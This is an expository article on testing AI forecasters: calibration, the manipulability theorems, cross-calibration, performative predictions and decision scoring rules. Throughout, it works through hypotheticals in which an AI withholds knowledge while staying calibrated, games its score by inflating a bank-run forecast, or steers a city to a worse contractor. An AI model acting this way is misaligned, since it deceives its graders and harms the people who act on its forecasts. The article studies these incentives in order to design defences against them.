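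Suppose the AI in the opening example has the goal of getting its users to buy insurance, and they buy it whenever the AI reports at least 0.6. On 100 questions, honest reports would lead to 50 purchases. The AI can instead combine the 50 events at 0.9 with 30 of those at 0.1. On average, 45 + 3 = 48 of these 80 events will happen, so it reports 0.6 for all 80 and 0.1 for the other 20, and its users buy insurance 80 times. The AI remains perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21.

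A less careful AI might report 0.7 for every event with a probability of 0.9, and 0.3 for every event with a probability of 0.1. It would get a better Brier score, 0.13, but the events it put at 0.7 would happen 90% of the time. A grader who relied on calibration would therefore suspect this AI rather than the other one, even though this one hid less.

### How an ignorant forecaster can become calibrated

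The opposite worry is that a forecaster knows nothing and wants to look informed. Economists and statisticians have studied this since Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). Its main theorem applies to a forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next forecast and may randomize its forecasts. The outcomes can follow any pattern and can even respond to earlier forecasts, but they cannot depend on the forecaster's current random draw. Under these conditions, there is a method that brings the calibration error below any chosen level, with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the sequence is long enough.

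The forecaster must randomize, because an opponent who could predict each report could make the event happen whenever the report was below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise. Every report would then differ from the event's frequency in its group by at least 0.5, so the calibration error would be at least 0.25.

In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra sketch a proof that treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster, who tries to keep the calibration error small, and an opponent called Nature, which chooses the outcomes to make it large. The number of questions is fixed, and the forecaster can report only the probabilities 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k* and so on up to 1.

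Suppose at first that Nature must reveal its strategy before the game starts. If the strategy involves chance, Nature reveals the odds but not the results. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of each event from the strategy and what has happened so far, and report the nearest permitted value. Over a long sequence, the events given the same report will occur with a frequency close to that report, and Foster and Vohra put the expected calibration error at no more than 1/*k*.

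The minimax theorem completes the proof. In a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, it makes no difference which player has to reveal its (possibly random) strategy first. The forecaster can keep the expected error to 1/*k* when it knows Nature's strategy, so it also has a single random strategy that achieves this against everything Nature could do. That strategy requires no knowledge of the subject of the questions.

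This version of the argument needs far more than *k*³ questions, which means far more than a thousand for forecasts in tenths and far more than a million for forecasts in whole percentages. Prophet Arena's first report had 1,367 resolved events. On most benchmarks, many questions are also open at the same time, so the forecaster does not learn each outcome before making its next forecast. An AI developer has easier ways to get good calibration, such as correcting the model's reports on past questions. The theorem matters because it shows that even perfect calibration over an unlimited record would not prove knowledge.

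### Tests that ignorance can pass

A harder test, which also checks calibration on selected days, can expose a forecaster that is calibrated overall. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days. A forecaster that gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But a grader who looked only at days that followed two dry ones would find that it always rained. Foster and Vohra's survey describes a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that by randomizing, an ignorant forecaster can still stay calibrated on every check in a countable list, which may include every check that a computer program could carry out.

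Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, covers tests of almost any form. His theorem has four conditions:

- The test gives its verdict after a fixed number of questions.
- It uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.
- A forecaster that reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whatever those probabilities are.
- The forecaster knows the test.

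If these hold, a forecaster that knows nothing about the events can randomize its reports so that it passes with probability at least 1 − *ε* on every possible sequence of outcomes. For example, if the test wrongly rejects a correct forecaster at most 5% of the time, the ignorant forecaster passes at least 95% of the time. The proof is again a game against Nature. A forecaster that knew Nature's strategy could pass with probability at least 1 − *ε* by reporting the true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, there is then a randomized strategy that does as well without that knowledge.

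Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, drop the fixed deadline, so the grader can collect data forever and reject the forecaster at any point. They assume that the test is future-independent, meaning a rejection can depend only on the outcomes and forecasts so far. An ignorant forecaster can then pass with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − *ε*. Eran Shmaya proved a similar result for tests that give a verdict only after an infinite record, assuming only a technical condition that any practical test would meet.

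In one of Olszewski and Sandroni's examples, the forecaster can pass the test without even randomizing. The test compares the forecaster's average report with the overall frequency of the events, and rejects the forecaster if the two are too far apart after a certain number of questions. The forecaster starts with 0.5, then reports 1 whenever its average is below the frequency and 0 whenever it is above, which amounts to repeating the last outcome. Whatever happens, its average report after *n* questions is exactly 0.5/*n* away from the frequency, or 0.005 after a hundred questions. If the events happen every other time, all its forecasts after the first are wrong, and its Brier score is close to 1.

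A test that uses logarithmic scores can still be easy to pass without knowledge. In another of their examples, the grader creates a rival by adding a fixed amount to each of the forecaster's reports up to 0.5 and subtracting it from each higher report. To pass, the forecaster must build up an ever larger lead over this rival in total logarithmic score. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will do so, but an ignorant one can also do so with a probability close to 1, so passing this test is not a sign of knowledge.

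Larger penalties do not solve the problem. Suppose the grader pays an expert in advance and fines it €100,000 if the test rejects it. If the test wrongly rejects a correct expert 5% of the time, the payment must be at least €5,000 to attract informed experts. But an ignorant expert that randomizes faces almost the same risk of a fine, so any payment slightly above €5,000 also attracts it. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) studies whether a different contract, whose payments depend on the outcomes, could reveal an expert's ability to learn. Even a contract that only informed experts would accept could not expose an AI that was hiding its knowledge, because the AI could refuse the contract.

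Keeping the test secret can help if the forecaster also doesn't know the odds with which the grader will choose each test. The forecaster may then fail, since Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single random strategy can pass every future-independent test. A forecaster that knows the odds can treat the random choice of test as one combined test and pass that.

### Why a good score is still evidence

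A Brier score of 0.09 is still informative despite these theorems. Nobody can guarantee a score below 0.25 on every sequence, because fair coin tosses give every forecaster an expected score of at least 0.25. So if a grader set a pass mark of 0.20, a forecaster could not guarantee a pass by randomizing.

Sandroni's theorem requires that a correct forecaster almost always pass, so it does not apply to a test with this pass mark. Someone who correctly gives a probability of 0.5 to each of a hundred coin tosses will score 0.25 and fail. A grader who uses a pass mark to exclude ignorant forecasters has to accept such failures. A low score over many unrelated questions is good evidence that the reports contained information, although the forecaster may have copied them from a market. A high score is much weaker evidence that the forecaster lacked information, because the events may have been hard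 to predict or the forecaster may have withheld information.

Colin Stewart generalizes this reply. He assumes that the grader starts with beliefs about which processes are likely to generate the events, and allows correct forecasters to fail with a small probability under those beliefs. Effective testing is then generally possible. The assumption seems reasonable for a weather service with a century of records. It is harder to apply to questions about wars or new technologies, where the grader's starting beliefs may be no better than the forecaster's.

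### Asking for a complete theory

Another way around the theorems is to ask for more than one probability per question. The test in Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) requires the expert to submit, before the first outcome, a complete theory that gives the probability of each event after every possible history. For three yes/no questions, this takes seven probabilities: one for the first event, two for the second (depending on whether the first happened) and four for the third. For a hundred questions it takes more than 10³⁰, so in practice the expert would have to supply a formula or a program.

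The grader begins with a list of sequences that covers every possible opening stretch of outcomes. For each sequence on the list, the grader marks all other sequences that share its opening, and makes the opening long enough that the expert's theory gives the marked sequences a tiny total probability. The grader repeats this with smaller and smaller totals. The expert fails if the actual sequence of outcomes is not on the list but is marked every time. The expert's theory gives this event probability zero, so an expert with the correct theory passes with probability one. But an expert that picks its theory at random is certain to fail on most sequences, whatever odds it uses to pick.

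"Most" is meant here in a topological sense. The sequences on which the ignorant expert might survive form a set of the "first category", which is topologically small but can still have probability 1. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that an ignorant expert can therefore take any finite list of processes that might generate the outcomes and randomize so that it is unlikely to fail under any of them. A grader who was sure that one of ten processes was at work could still be fooled, even though the ignorant expert would fail on most sequences in this sense. The verdict also depends on an infinite record. Foster and Vohra describe a related test that rejects ignorant experts after a finite time, but that time can be extremely long.

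The grader can require less if it rules out some theories from the start. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) consider the kind of theories that statisticians normally use, in which an expert learns from the data and eventually has little left to learn. The expert must name a date by which it will be able to predict future frequencies sharply, such as the thousandth toss of a coin with an unknown bias. An expert that knows the process passes, and an ignorant one cannot manipulate the test. The paper also shows that no such test exists if the expert may submit any theory.

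### What a better rival reveals

Most AI benchmarks grade many forecasters on the same questions, so the grader can also compare their reports. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a "cross-calibration" test that does this. Ordinary calibration groups questions by one forecaster's report, while cross-calibration groups them by the combination of all the forecasters' reports. If one forecaster keeps saying 40% on questions where another says 30%, at least one of them must fail the test, because the events cannot happen at both rates.

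This test would catch the AI from the opening example if an honest rival had the same knowledge. Among the events the AI forecasts at 0.5, those the rival forecasts at 0.9 happen 90% of the time, and those the rival forecasts at 0.1 happen 10% of the time. The AI's calibration was perfect only because the grader had pooled these two groups.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass their test, whatever the other forecasters do. If such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one is certain to fail unless the true process belongs to a first-category (topologically small) set. The forecasters must report simultaneously, because an ignorant one could otherwise copy its rival's report.

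In *Comparative testing of experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that a simple test can always identify which of two experts is informed, with any desired precision and within a fixed time. Foster and Vohra note that the test can be read as a likelihood-ratio test, which amounts to comparing total logarithmic scores. Suppose the honest forecaster in the example competes against one that always says 0.5. If the outcome the honest forecaster rated more likely occurs in 18 of the first 20 events, its forecasts gave the observed sequence about 1,570 times the probability that its rival's did.

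A rival changes the earlier results because an ignorant forecaster cannot predict what the rival will report. If the ignorant forecaster knew the rival's method and how the grader would compare the two forecasters, it would in effect face a known test and could prepare a randomized strategy to pass it.

Both results assume that one of the forecasters is informed. Foster and Vohra report that Olszewski and Sandroni proved that when no forecaster knows the truth, each can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test, however the events turn out. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of cross-calibration that two ignorant forecasters cannot both pass, except on a small set of sequences. However, this version also fails some forecasters that know the truth.

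A rival's better score shows that some of the uncertainty was reducible. If the rival scores 0.09 where the AI scored 0.25, someone could have avoided at least 0.16 of the AI's loss. But a grader worried about withheld knowledge cannot tell from this whether the AI lacked the rival's information, misused it or withheld it.

The best rival's score also gives only a minimum for how much of the AI's loss was avoidable. Suppose the rival has a clue to which events are likely, but the clue is wrong a quarter of the time. Its honest reports are 0.7 and 0.3, and it scores 0.21. The grader learns that the AI could have avoided 0.04 of its loss, when it could have avoided 0.16. If every rival lacks the relevant knowledge, or withholds it, they all report 0.5 and score 0.25. The questions then look like coin tosses, and adding more forecasters of the same kind will not change that. This is a real possibility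 with language models, since several entries on a leaderboard may be versions of one model or may have learned from much the same text.

### Limits on computation

Sandroni proved that a strategy for passing the test exists, but not that anyone could calculate it. Lance Fortnow and Vohra used this gap to design a test based on factoring, the problem of finding which smaller numbers multiply to give a large one. As Foster and Vohra describe it, the test treats the outcomes as the digits of a number followed by a list of its possible factors. When the list is correct, the test fails any forecaster that had not given that list a high probability. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, although checking the answer is easy.

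Foster and Vohra conclude that the relative complexity of the test and the forecaster matters, and that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. Most grading of AI systems fits this description, since a one-line formula scores a large model's forecasts.

Limits on computing power protect the grader in some settings, as the factoring test shows, but not in general. *Can theories be tested?*, a later paper that uses ideas from cryptography, assumes that Nature, the test and the forecaster all have limited computing power. It also requires the test to pass a forecaster that knows how Nature generates the outcomes. Under these assumptions, a completely uninformed forecaster can pass every such test with high probability.

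### Equal probabilities reached for different reasons

Knowledge can also stay hidden when a forecaster reports exactly what it believes. Suppose two AI systems each give a probability of 0.3 that a bridge will close within a year. One has found that 30% of similar bridges close in a typical year. The other has read the engineers' notes and knows that the probability depends on whether a suspected crack is real. It thinks the crack has a 0.25 probability of being real, and that the bridge will close with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. Its overall probability is therefore 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

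Both systems forecast 0.3, so they get the same score whether or not the bridge closes, and this would hold for a thousand such bridges. But the second system's reasons would be much more useful to the town, because an inspection could change the probability from 0.3 to either 0.9 or 0.1.

The grader could ask both systems what they would forecast if an inspection found a crack. Olszewski and Sandroni found this kind of contingent prediction useful, and a system that had information about the crack could answer 0.9. But the grader would have to know enough to ask about cracks, and the town would have to carry out the inspection. The grader could then score only the forecast for the result that the inspection produced. A system could also hide its information by answering 0.3 again.

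In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, described a related problem that it called "eliciting latent knowledge". In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the picture looks normal. People could train the AI to answer questions about the diamond by rewarding answers they judge correct. It might then learn to report what it knows, or what a person watching the screen would believe. Both ways of answering earn the same reward whenever the people's judgement is right. When the camera is wrong, the two answers differ and the people do not know which one to reward.

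## Models of forecasts that change the outcome or depend on a decision

An AI system publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run this week, and the bank's depositors read it. If it reports 0.5, enough of them withdraw their money to make a run 50% likely. If it reports 0.95, many more withdraw, and a run becomes 95% likely. Each forecast matches the resulting probability of a run, but their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so a system that optimizes only its expected score will report 0.95 rather than 0.5, even though this makes a run more likely.

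A forecast is performative if its publication changes the probability of what it predicts. The honesty proofs hold the forecaster's belief fixed while its report varies, but here the belief depends on the report. Let *f*(*p*) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has reported *p*. Then

expected Brier score = *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) + (*p* − *f*(*p*))²

The first term was constant in the original proof, but the forecaster can now lower it by making the event more predictable. The second term still penalizes inaccuracy.

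### Fixed points

A report is a fixed point if it equals the probability of the event after its publication, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat fixed points as the standard of honesty, because a reader can rely on such a number. In their own bank-run example, the probability of a run is

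*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Report | Probability of a run after the report | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The reports 0.1 and 0.9 earn the same score, although 0.1 leaves the bank fairly safe and 0.9 probably destroys it. The best-scoring report is 1, which is not a fixed point because it overstates the resulting probability of a run by 0.054. That error adds only 0.003 to the score, while the extra withdrawals make the run easier to predict.

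Every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case in which that probability is the only fixed point but another report scores better. Such cases are also typical. If *f* is a random smooth function from a broad family, the probability that the best report is a fixed point between 0 and 1 is zero. Near a fixed point, the penalty for a small misreport is negligible because it is proportional to the square of the misreport, but the effect on the event's predictability is usually proportional to the misreport itself.

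Sometimes no fixed point exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 0.5, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above 0.5 leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. This can happen only because the government's response jumps at 0.5. If the probability of the event changes continuously with the forecast, at least one fixed point exists.

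### How far the best report can be from the truth

For a yes/no question under the Brier score, the size of the error follows from the formula above. At the best report, the slope of the expected score is zero (unless the best report is 0 or 1), which gives

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − 0.5)

Here *f*′(*p*) measures how strongly the event responds to the report. The error is larger when this response is stronger and when the report is further from 0.5.

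If an event's only fixed point is 0.7 and its probability rises by 0.2 for each 1.0 added to the report, the report with the best expected score is 0.767. That report makes the event's probability 0.713, so it is too high by 0.053. Compared with reporting 0.7, it improves the forecaster's expected score only from 0.210 to 0.207, but it gives the reader a less accurate number.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove general limits on this error. For a yes/no question under the Brier score, if the response is never stronger than *L*, the best report differs from the event's probability by at most *L*/2. If *L* is below 1, the report is also within *L*/(2(1 − *L*)) of the fixed point. With a response of 0.2, these limits are 0.1 and 0.125. In their calculations, straight-line responses reached both limits for *L* up to 0.5, where the best report can differ from the event's probability by 0.25.

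They also calculated the best reports for 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual probabilities, was 0.10. These figures describe what a perfect score-maximizer would do in simple artificial worlds, not what real forecasters did.

### Rules that limit the error

With two outcomes, the grader can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they want if they know a limit on how strongly the event can respond to the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules, which correspond to the curve *G*(*p*) = *e*^(*kp*) in the earlier construction from tangents, with higher scores better. The error at the best report is *f*′(*p*)/*k*, so if *f*′(*p*) is at most 0.2, setting *k* to 20 keeps the error within 0.01.

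The penalty for the same small misreport varies enormously with the model's belief. With *k* at 20, it is 28 times as large at a belief of 2/3 as at 1/2, and nearly nine million times as large at 0.9 as at 0.1. A model trained on this score might therefore learn very little about getting low probabilities right. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalty varies exponentially under every rule with such tight error limits. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

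A nearly honest forecaster may still prefer one fixed point to another. Under this exponential rule, the AI in the bank-run example would report close to 0.9, because the highest fixed point earns the best score. Reversing the curve would make it report close to 0.1, but whoever set the rule would have to know in advance which outcome they wanted.

Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) studies yes/no forecasts in a model where the user can audit the forecaster. Strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation in this model too, but Chan constructs a simple class of rules that deters it.

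A developer could instead change how the forecaster learns, by repeatedly training a model on the outcomes that followed its previous report and treating those outcomes as fixed. This training does not reward the model for choosing a report for its effects. In the bank-run example, a first report of 0.5 leads to a run probability of 0.476, which becomes the next report, and later reports fall gradually to 0.1. After a first report of 0.7, reports rise to 0.9. The final forecast is accurate in both cases, but the probability of a run depends on the first report.

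Most training of AI forecasters uses past events, which the model's reports cannot influence. This removes the direct reward for manipulation, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes how manipulation could still arise. A model might search for the report with the best expected score and, once deployed, account for its own influence. Competition between deployed models could also favour those whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable.

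### When the forecast decides which plan goes ahead

If a forecast changes the outcome only by changing what people do, the grader can ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can say that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements are correct whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues call such a question "forecast-invariant", meaning that the forecast has no further effect on the outcome once the action is known.

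This works only if each action is described in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without specifying the dish. A forecast that they will not enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap, which helps the forecast come true. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the grader knows only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the action accounts for every route from the forecast to the outcome.

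Conditional forecasts create a different incentive to lie. Suppose a city must hire one of two contractors to repair a bridge, and it hires whichever one an AI forecasts is more likely to finish on time. The AI knows that contractor A would finish on time with probability 0.5 and contractor B with probability 0.25.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | City hires | Chance of finishing on time | Expected Brier score |
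|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The AI gets the city to hire the worse contractor, whose result is easier to predict, by understating A's chances. Nobody scores the false forecast, because A never does the work. Over a hundred such decisions, the AI would appear perfectly calibrated and have a better Brier score than an honest AI, but half as many repairs would finish on time.

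The probabilities in this example come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. As Hudson recounts, they proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent such manipulation by a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the grader does not have to build its own preferences into the score.

### Choosing at random

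The city can restore the incentive to forecast honestly by giving every contractor some chance of getting the job. It then scores the forecast for the chosen contractor with an ordinary strictly proper rule and divides the score by the probability it gave that contractor of being chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) calls this method a decision scoring rule.

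Suppose the city hires the contractor with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If the AI is honest, its expected score is

0.9 × (0.25/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.1875/0.1) = 0.4375

The chances cancel, leaving the sum of the expected scores for the two contractors. If the AI reports 0.2 for A, the contractors' chances of being hired swap but still cancel. The AI's expected score for A worsens from 0.25 to 0.34, bringing its total to 0.5275. Steering the city's choice no longer helps the AI, because both contractors count equally in the expected score however likely the city is to hire each one.

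Chen and colleagues prove that a market gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if the decision maker chooses with some randomness. The forecasters do not need to know the exact odds, but they must trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) also makes this point.

Under this method, the city must sometimes hire the contractor it expects to do worse. A 10% chance of hiring B lowers the chance of finishing on time from 50% to 47.5%. Lowering the chance of hiring B to 1% would almost eliminate this loss, but the city would then have to multiply B's score by 100 whenever it hired B. Such a score is a very noisy training signal, and Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. If one of the plans could kill people, nobody should carry it out just to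 check a forecast, and a forecaster may not believe that anyone would.

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid the random draw. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes grading forecasts of related quantities that the grader can observe no matter which action it takes. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report their forecasts simultaneously, so each person is unsure what the combined forecasts will lead the grader to do. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty can replace the random draw.

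The evidence that learning systems can use decision scoring rules comes from simulations. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used these rules to train software agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson shows that a second forecaster can remove the need for randomness. Each forecaster receives its own score on the chosen plan minus the average score of the others, as in the competitive scoring scheme described earlier. A plan that is easier to forecast improves everyone's score, so it gives no forecaster an advantage.

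Suppose two AIs advise the city, which uses the more favourable forecast for each contractor. If both report 0.2 for A, the city hires B and the AIs get the same score. But if either one reports the true 0.5 instead, the city hires A, and the honest AI's expected Brier score is 0.09 better than the other's. If one AI exaggerates B's chances to 0.6 and the other is honest, the city hires B, and the exaggerating AI's expected score is 0.1225 worse.

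Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this scheme, the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Among symmetric scoring rules, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that. The method also works with many plans. A city could find the best of a thousand in about ten comparisons by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining list with the other.

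The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the result can fail when they don't. Suppose both AIs know that A has a 0.5 chance of finishing on time. The first also knows that B's chance is 0.45, while the second thinks it is 0.1. If both report what they believe, the city hires A and they tie. If the first reports 0.51 for B, the city hires B, the worse contractor, and the first AI expects to lead by 0.35² − 0.06² = 0.119 because its rival knows less about B.

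Copies of one model would have more equal knowledge, but they might reason so much alike that they never give different forecasts. If both AIs give the same dishonest forecast, they tie, just as they would if both were honest. That shared dishonesty is unstable only if one AI can gain by giving a different forecast from the other.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the choice of action. Without the zero-sum score, the networks became more accurate about the actions the simulated decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results also stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker did better.

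In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster, and by more, than removing the reward for it. The two predictions differed slightly because the method randomly switched off parts of the network, so the result is some evidence that the forecasters need not agree exactly. The experiment did not test forecasters with substantially different knowledge.

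### Honesty about the chosen plan and about the others

Boeken and colleagues separate two requirements that earlier work had often combined. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right about every action that could happen after the forecast, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that have no chance of happening after it. In the contractor example, the dishonest AI's forecast is right about B, so it is observationally correct, but it is wrong about A, so it is not counterfactually correct.

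A scoring rule is observationally proper if an observationally correct forecast earns the best expected score, and strictly so if only such forecasts do. Counterfactual properness is defined the same way, using counterfactually correct forecasts. In the contractor example, the Brier score is observationally strictly proper but not counterfactually proper.

If the grader might respond to forecasts in any way, an ordinary scoring rule can fail on both counts. Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of finishing on time and B has a 0.9 chance, but the city distrusts any forecast above 0.85 and hires the other contractor. An honest AI gets A hired and expects a score of 0.25. If it reports 0.85 for B instead, B is hired and it expects a better score, 0.0925. The forecast with the best expected score is therefore wrong even about the contractor who is hired. Boeken and colleagues prove that essentially no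 ordinary scoring rule is observationally proper across all such ways of choosing, even if the question is forecast-invariant and every action has some chance of being chosen. Dividing the score by the chosen action's probability avoids this result because the score then depends on how the grader chose as well as on the forecast and outcome.

If the grader always takes the action that looks best for its goals given the forecasts, it can reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out, such as 1 point for a repair that finishes on time and 0 otherwise. The AI then has a higher expected score if the city hires the better contractor, but it gains nothing more by giving exact probabilities. Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy bonus. If the grader knows that the plans always differ in expected value by more than some amount, the bonus is an ordinary score between 0 and 1 multiplied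 by that amount.

In the original contractor example, the difference is 0.25, so the city could safely use a multiplier of 0.2. If the bonus is 1 minus the Brier score, the AI expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 from reporting honestly. Steering the city to B would earn it 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125. Reporting 0.7 for A would still get A hired, but would earn the AI 0.642.

This method requires the grader to state its goals as a formula, which is often the hardest part of supervising an AI system. It also lets the AI report any probability for B that would not change the decision. Boeken and colleagues show that when the grader always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can make honest forecasts about the rejected actions the AI's only optimal strategy.

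Their other proposal is to remove the reward for predictability by grading only the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces. The grader has to estimate that probability from several outcomes. If *n* outcomes follow a forecast *p* for one action, and a fraction *q* of them are "yes", the estimate for the Brier score is

(*q* − *p*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1)

The subtraction corrects for the small-sample bias described earlier. For example, a forecast of 0.5 followed by 4 successes in 10 scores 0.01 − 0.0267 = −0.0167. Individual estimates can be negative, but they are correct on average. In the opening example, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.95 both have an expected score of zero, so the AI gains nothing by making a bank run more likely.

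This requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, but each bank goes through a given week only once. A grader could pool similar questions about different banks, but the score would then measure calibration. A forecaster that knew only the average failure rate could get a perfect score.

| Method | Honesty about the chosen plan | Honesty about rejected plans | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
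| Ordinary score, any way of choosing | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | None |
| Score divided by the plan's chance | Only best strategy | Only best strategy | Every plan has some chance |
| Own score minus rivals' average | Only best strategy | Ties with some false reports | Forecasters all know the true probabilities |
| Reward for results plus accuracy bonus | Only best strategy | Ties with some false reports | Grader can state its goals and knows a minimum difference between plans |
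| Estimated gap from the true probability | Only best strategy | Ties with some false reports | Repeated outcomes under the same conditions |

### How well AI systems answer conditional questions

An AI could also give bad conditional forecasts simply because it lacks the skill to make good ones. In 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported on conversations with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, which had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what they were being asked.

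The post gives no scores for that test, and the systems involved are now old. The experts expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models became more capable. They thought current systems were still worse than the best superforecasters, but would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. The institute was working on a new benchmark to find out.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer such forecasts as a feature. A customer who acts on these forecasts creates the conditions for the steering problem. However, the work on steering described above consists of proofs, calculations and small simulations, and none of it documents a deployed AI forecaster manipulating a decision.

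Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker, because what tends to happen after an action may differ from what the action causes. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time in a weak economy and 40% in a strong one. A recession follows 60% of the time in a weak economy and 20% in a strong one. The correct forecast of a recession is then 47% if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses, even though the election result has no effect on the risk. A strictly proper score rewards these two forecasts, but a voter would be mistaken to treat them as a reason to vote against the opposition.

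Asking about each state of the economy separately would reveal this, since the forecasts would be 60% or 20% regardless of the winner. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through but only a modest expense with an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works.

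Such forecasts are hard to check because no one can observe what would have happened under the other choice. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, an open version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure how often each outcome occurs under both choices. They can then grade an AI's forecast for the plan that a real decision-maker would have rejected.

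## Evidence from people: laboratory experiments and forecasting tournaments

To check whether a strictly proper rule makes people report honestly, economists can tell them a probability and use the rule to pay them for their reports. If an urn holds 80 red balls and 20 blue ones, the honest forecast for drawing a red ball is 0.8, and any other report is a mistake or a distortion. Tournament organisers cannot make this check because they don't know what entrants believe.

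### Why cautious people report closer to 0.5

Suppose an experimenter pays $8 × (1 − Brier score) for a forecast of that draw.

| Report | Pay if red | Pay if blue | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $7.68 | $2.88 | $6.72 |
| 0.7 | $7.28 | $4.08 | $6.64 |
| 0.5 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |

Reporting 0.7 lowers average pay by 8 cents but raises pay in the bad case by $1.20. Risk-averse people will accept that trade. *Lossed in Translation* (2015) offers another explanation, loss aversion, meaning that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Loss aversion can explain why people shift their reports towards 0.5, and why those with moderate beliefs often report exactly 0.5.

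Hossain and Okui (2010), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed paying people with a chance of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the $8 if the Brier score is below it. When the chance of red is 80%, a report of 0.8 wins with probability 96% if the ball is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall, while a report of 0.7 wins with probability 83%. Since the person gets either $8 or nothing, anyone who prefers $8 maximizes their chance of winning by reporting honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. The method does not help if the person has a private stake in the event.

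The evidence on lottery payment is mixed. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink found in 1999 that lottery rewards made people behave less like risk-neutral decision-makers than money did, a result Hossain and Okui acknowledge in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). In Hossain and Okui's own experiment, reports were closer to the true probability under lottery payment than under payment by the Brier score. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found that lottery rewards did make people report probabilities as if they were risk-neutral.

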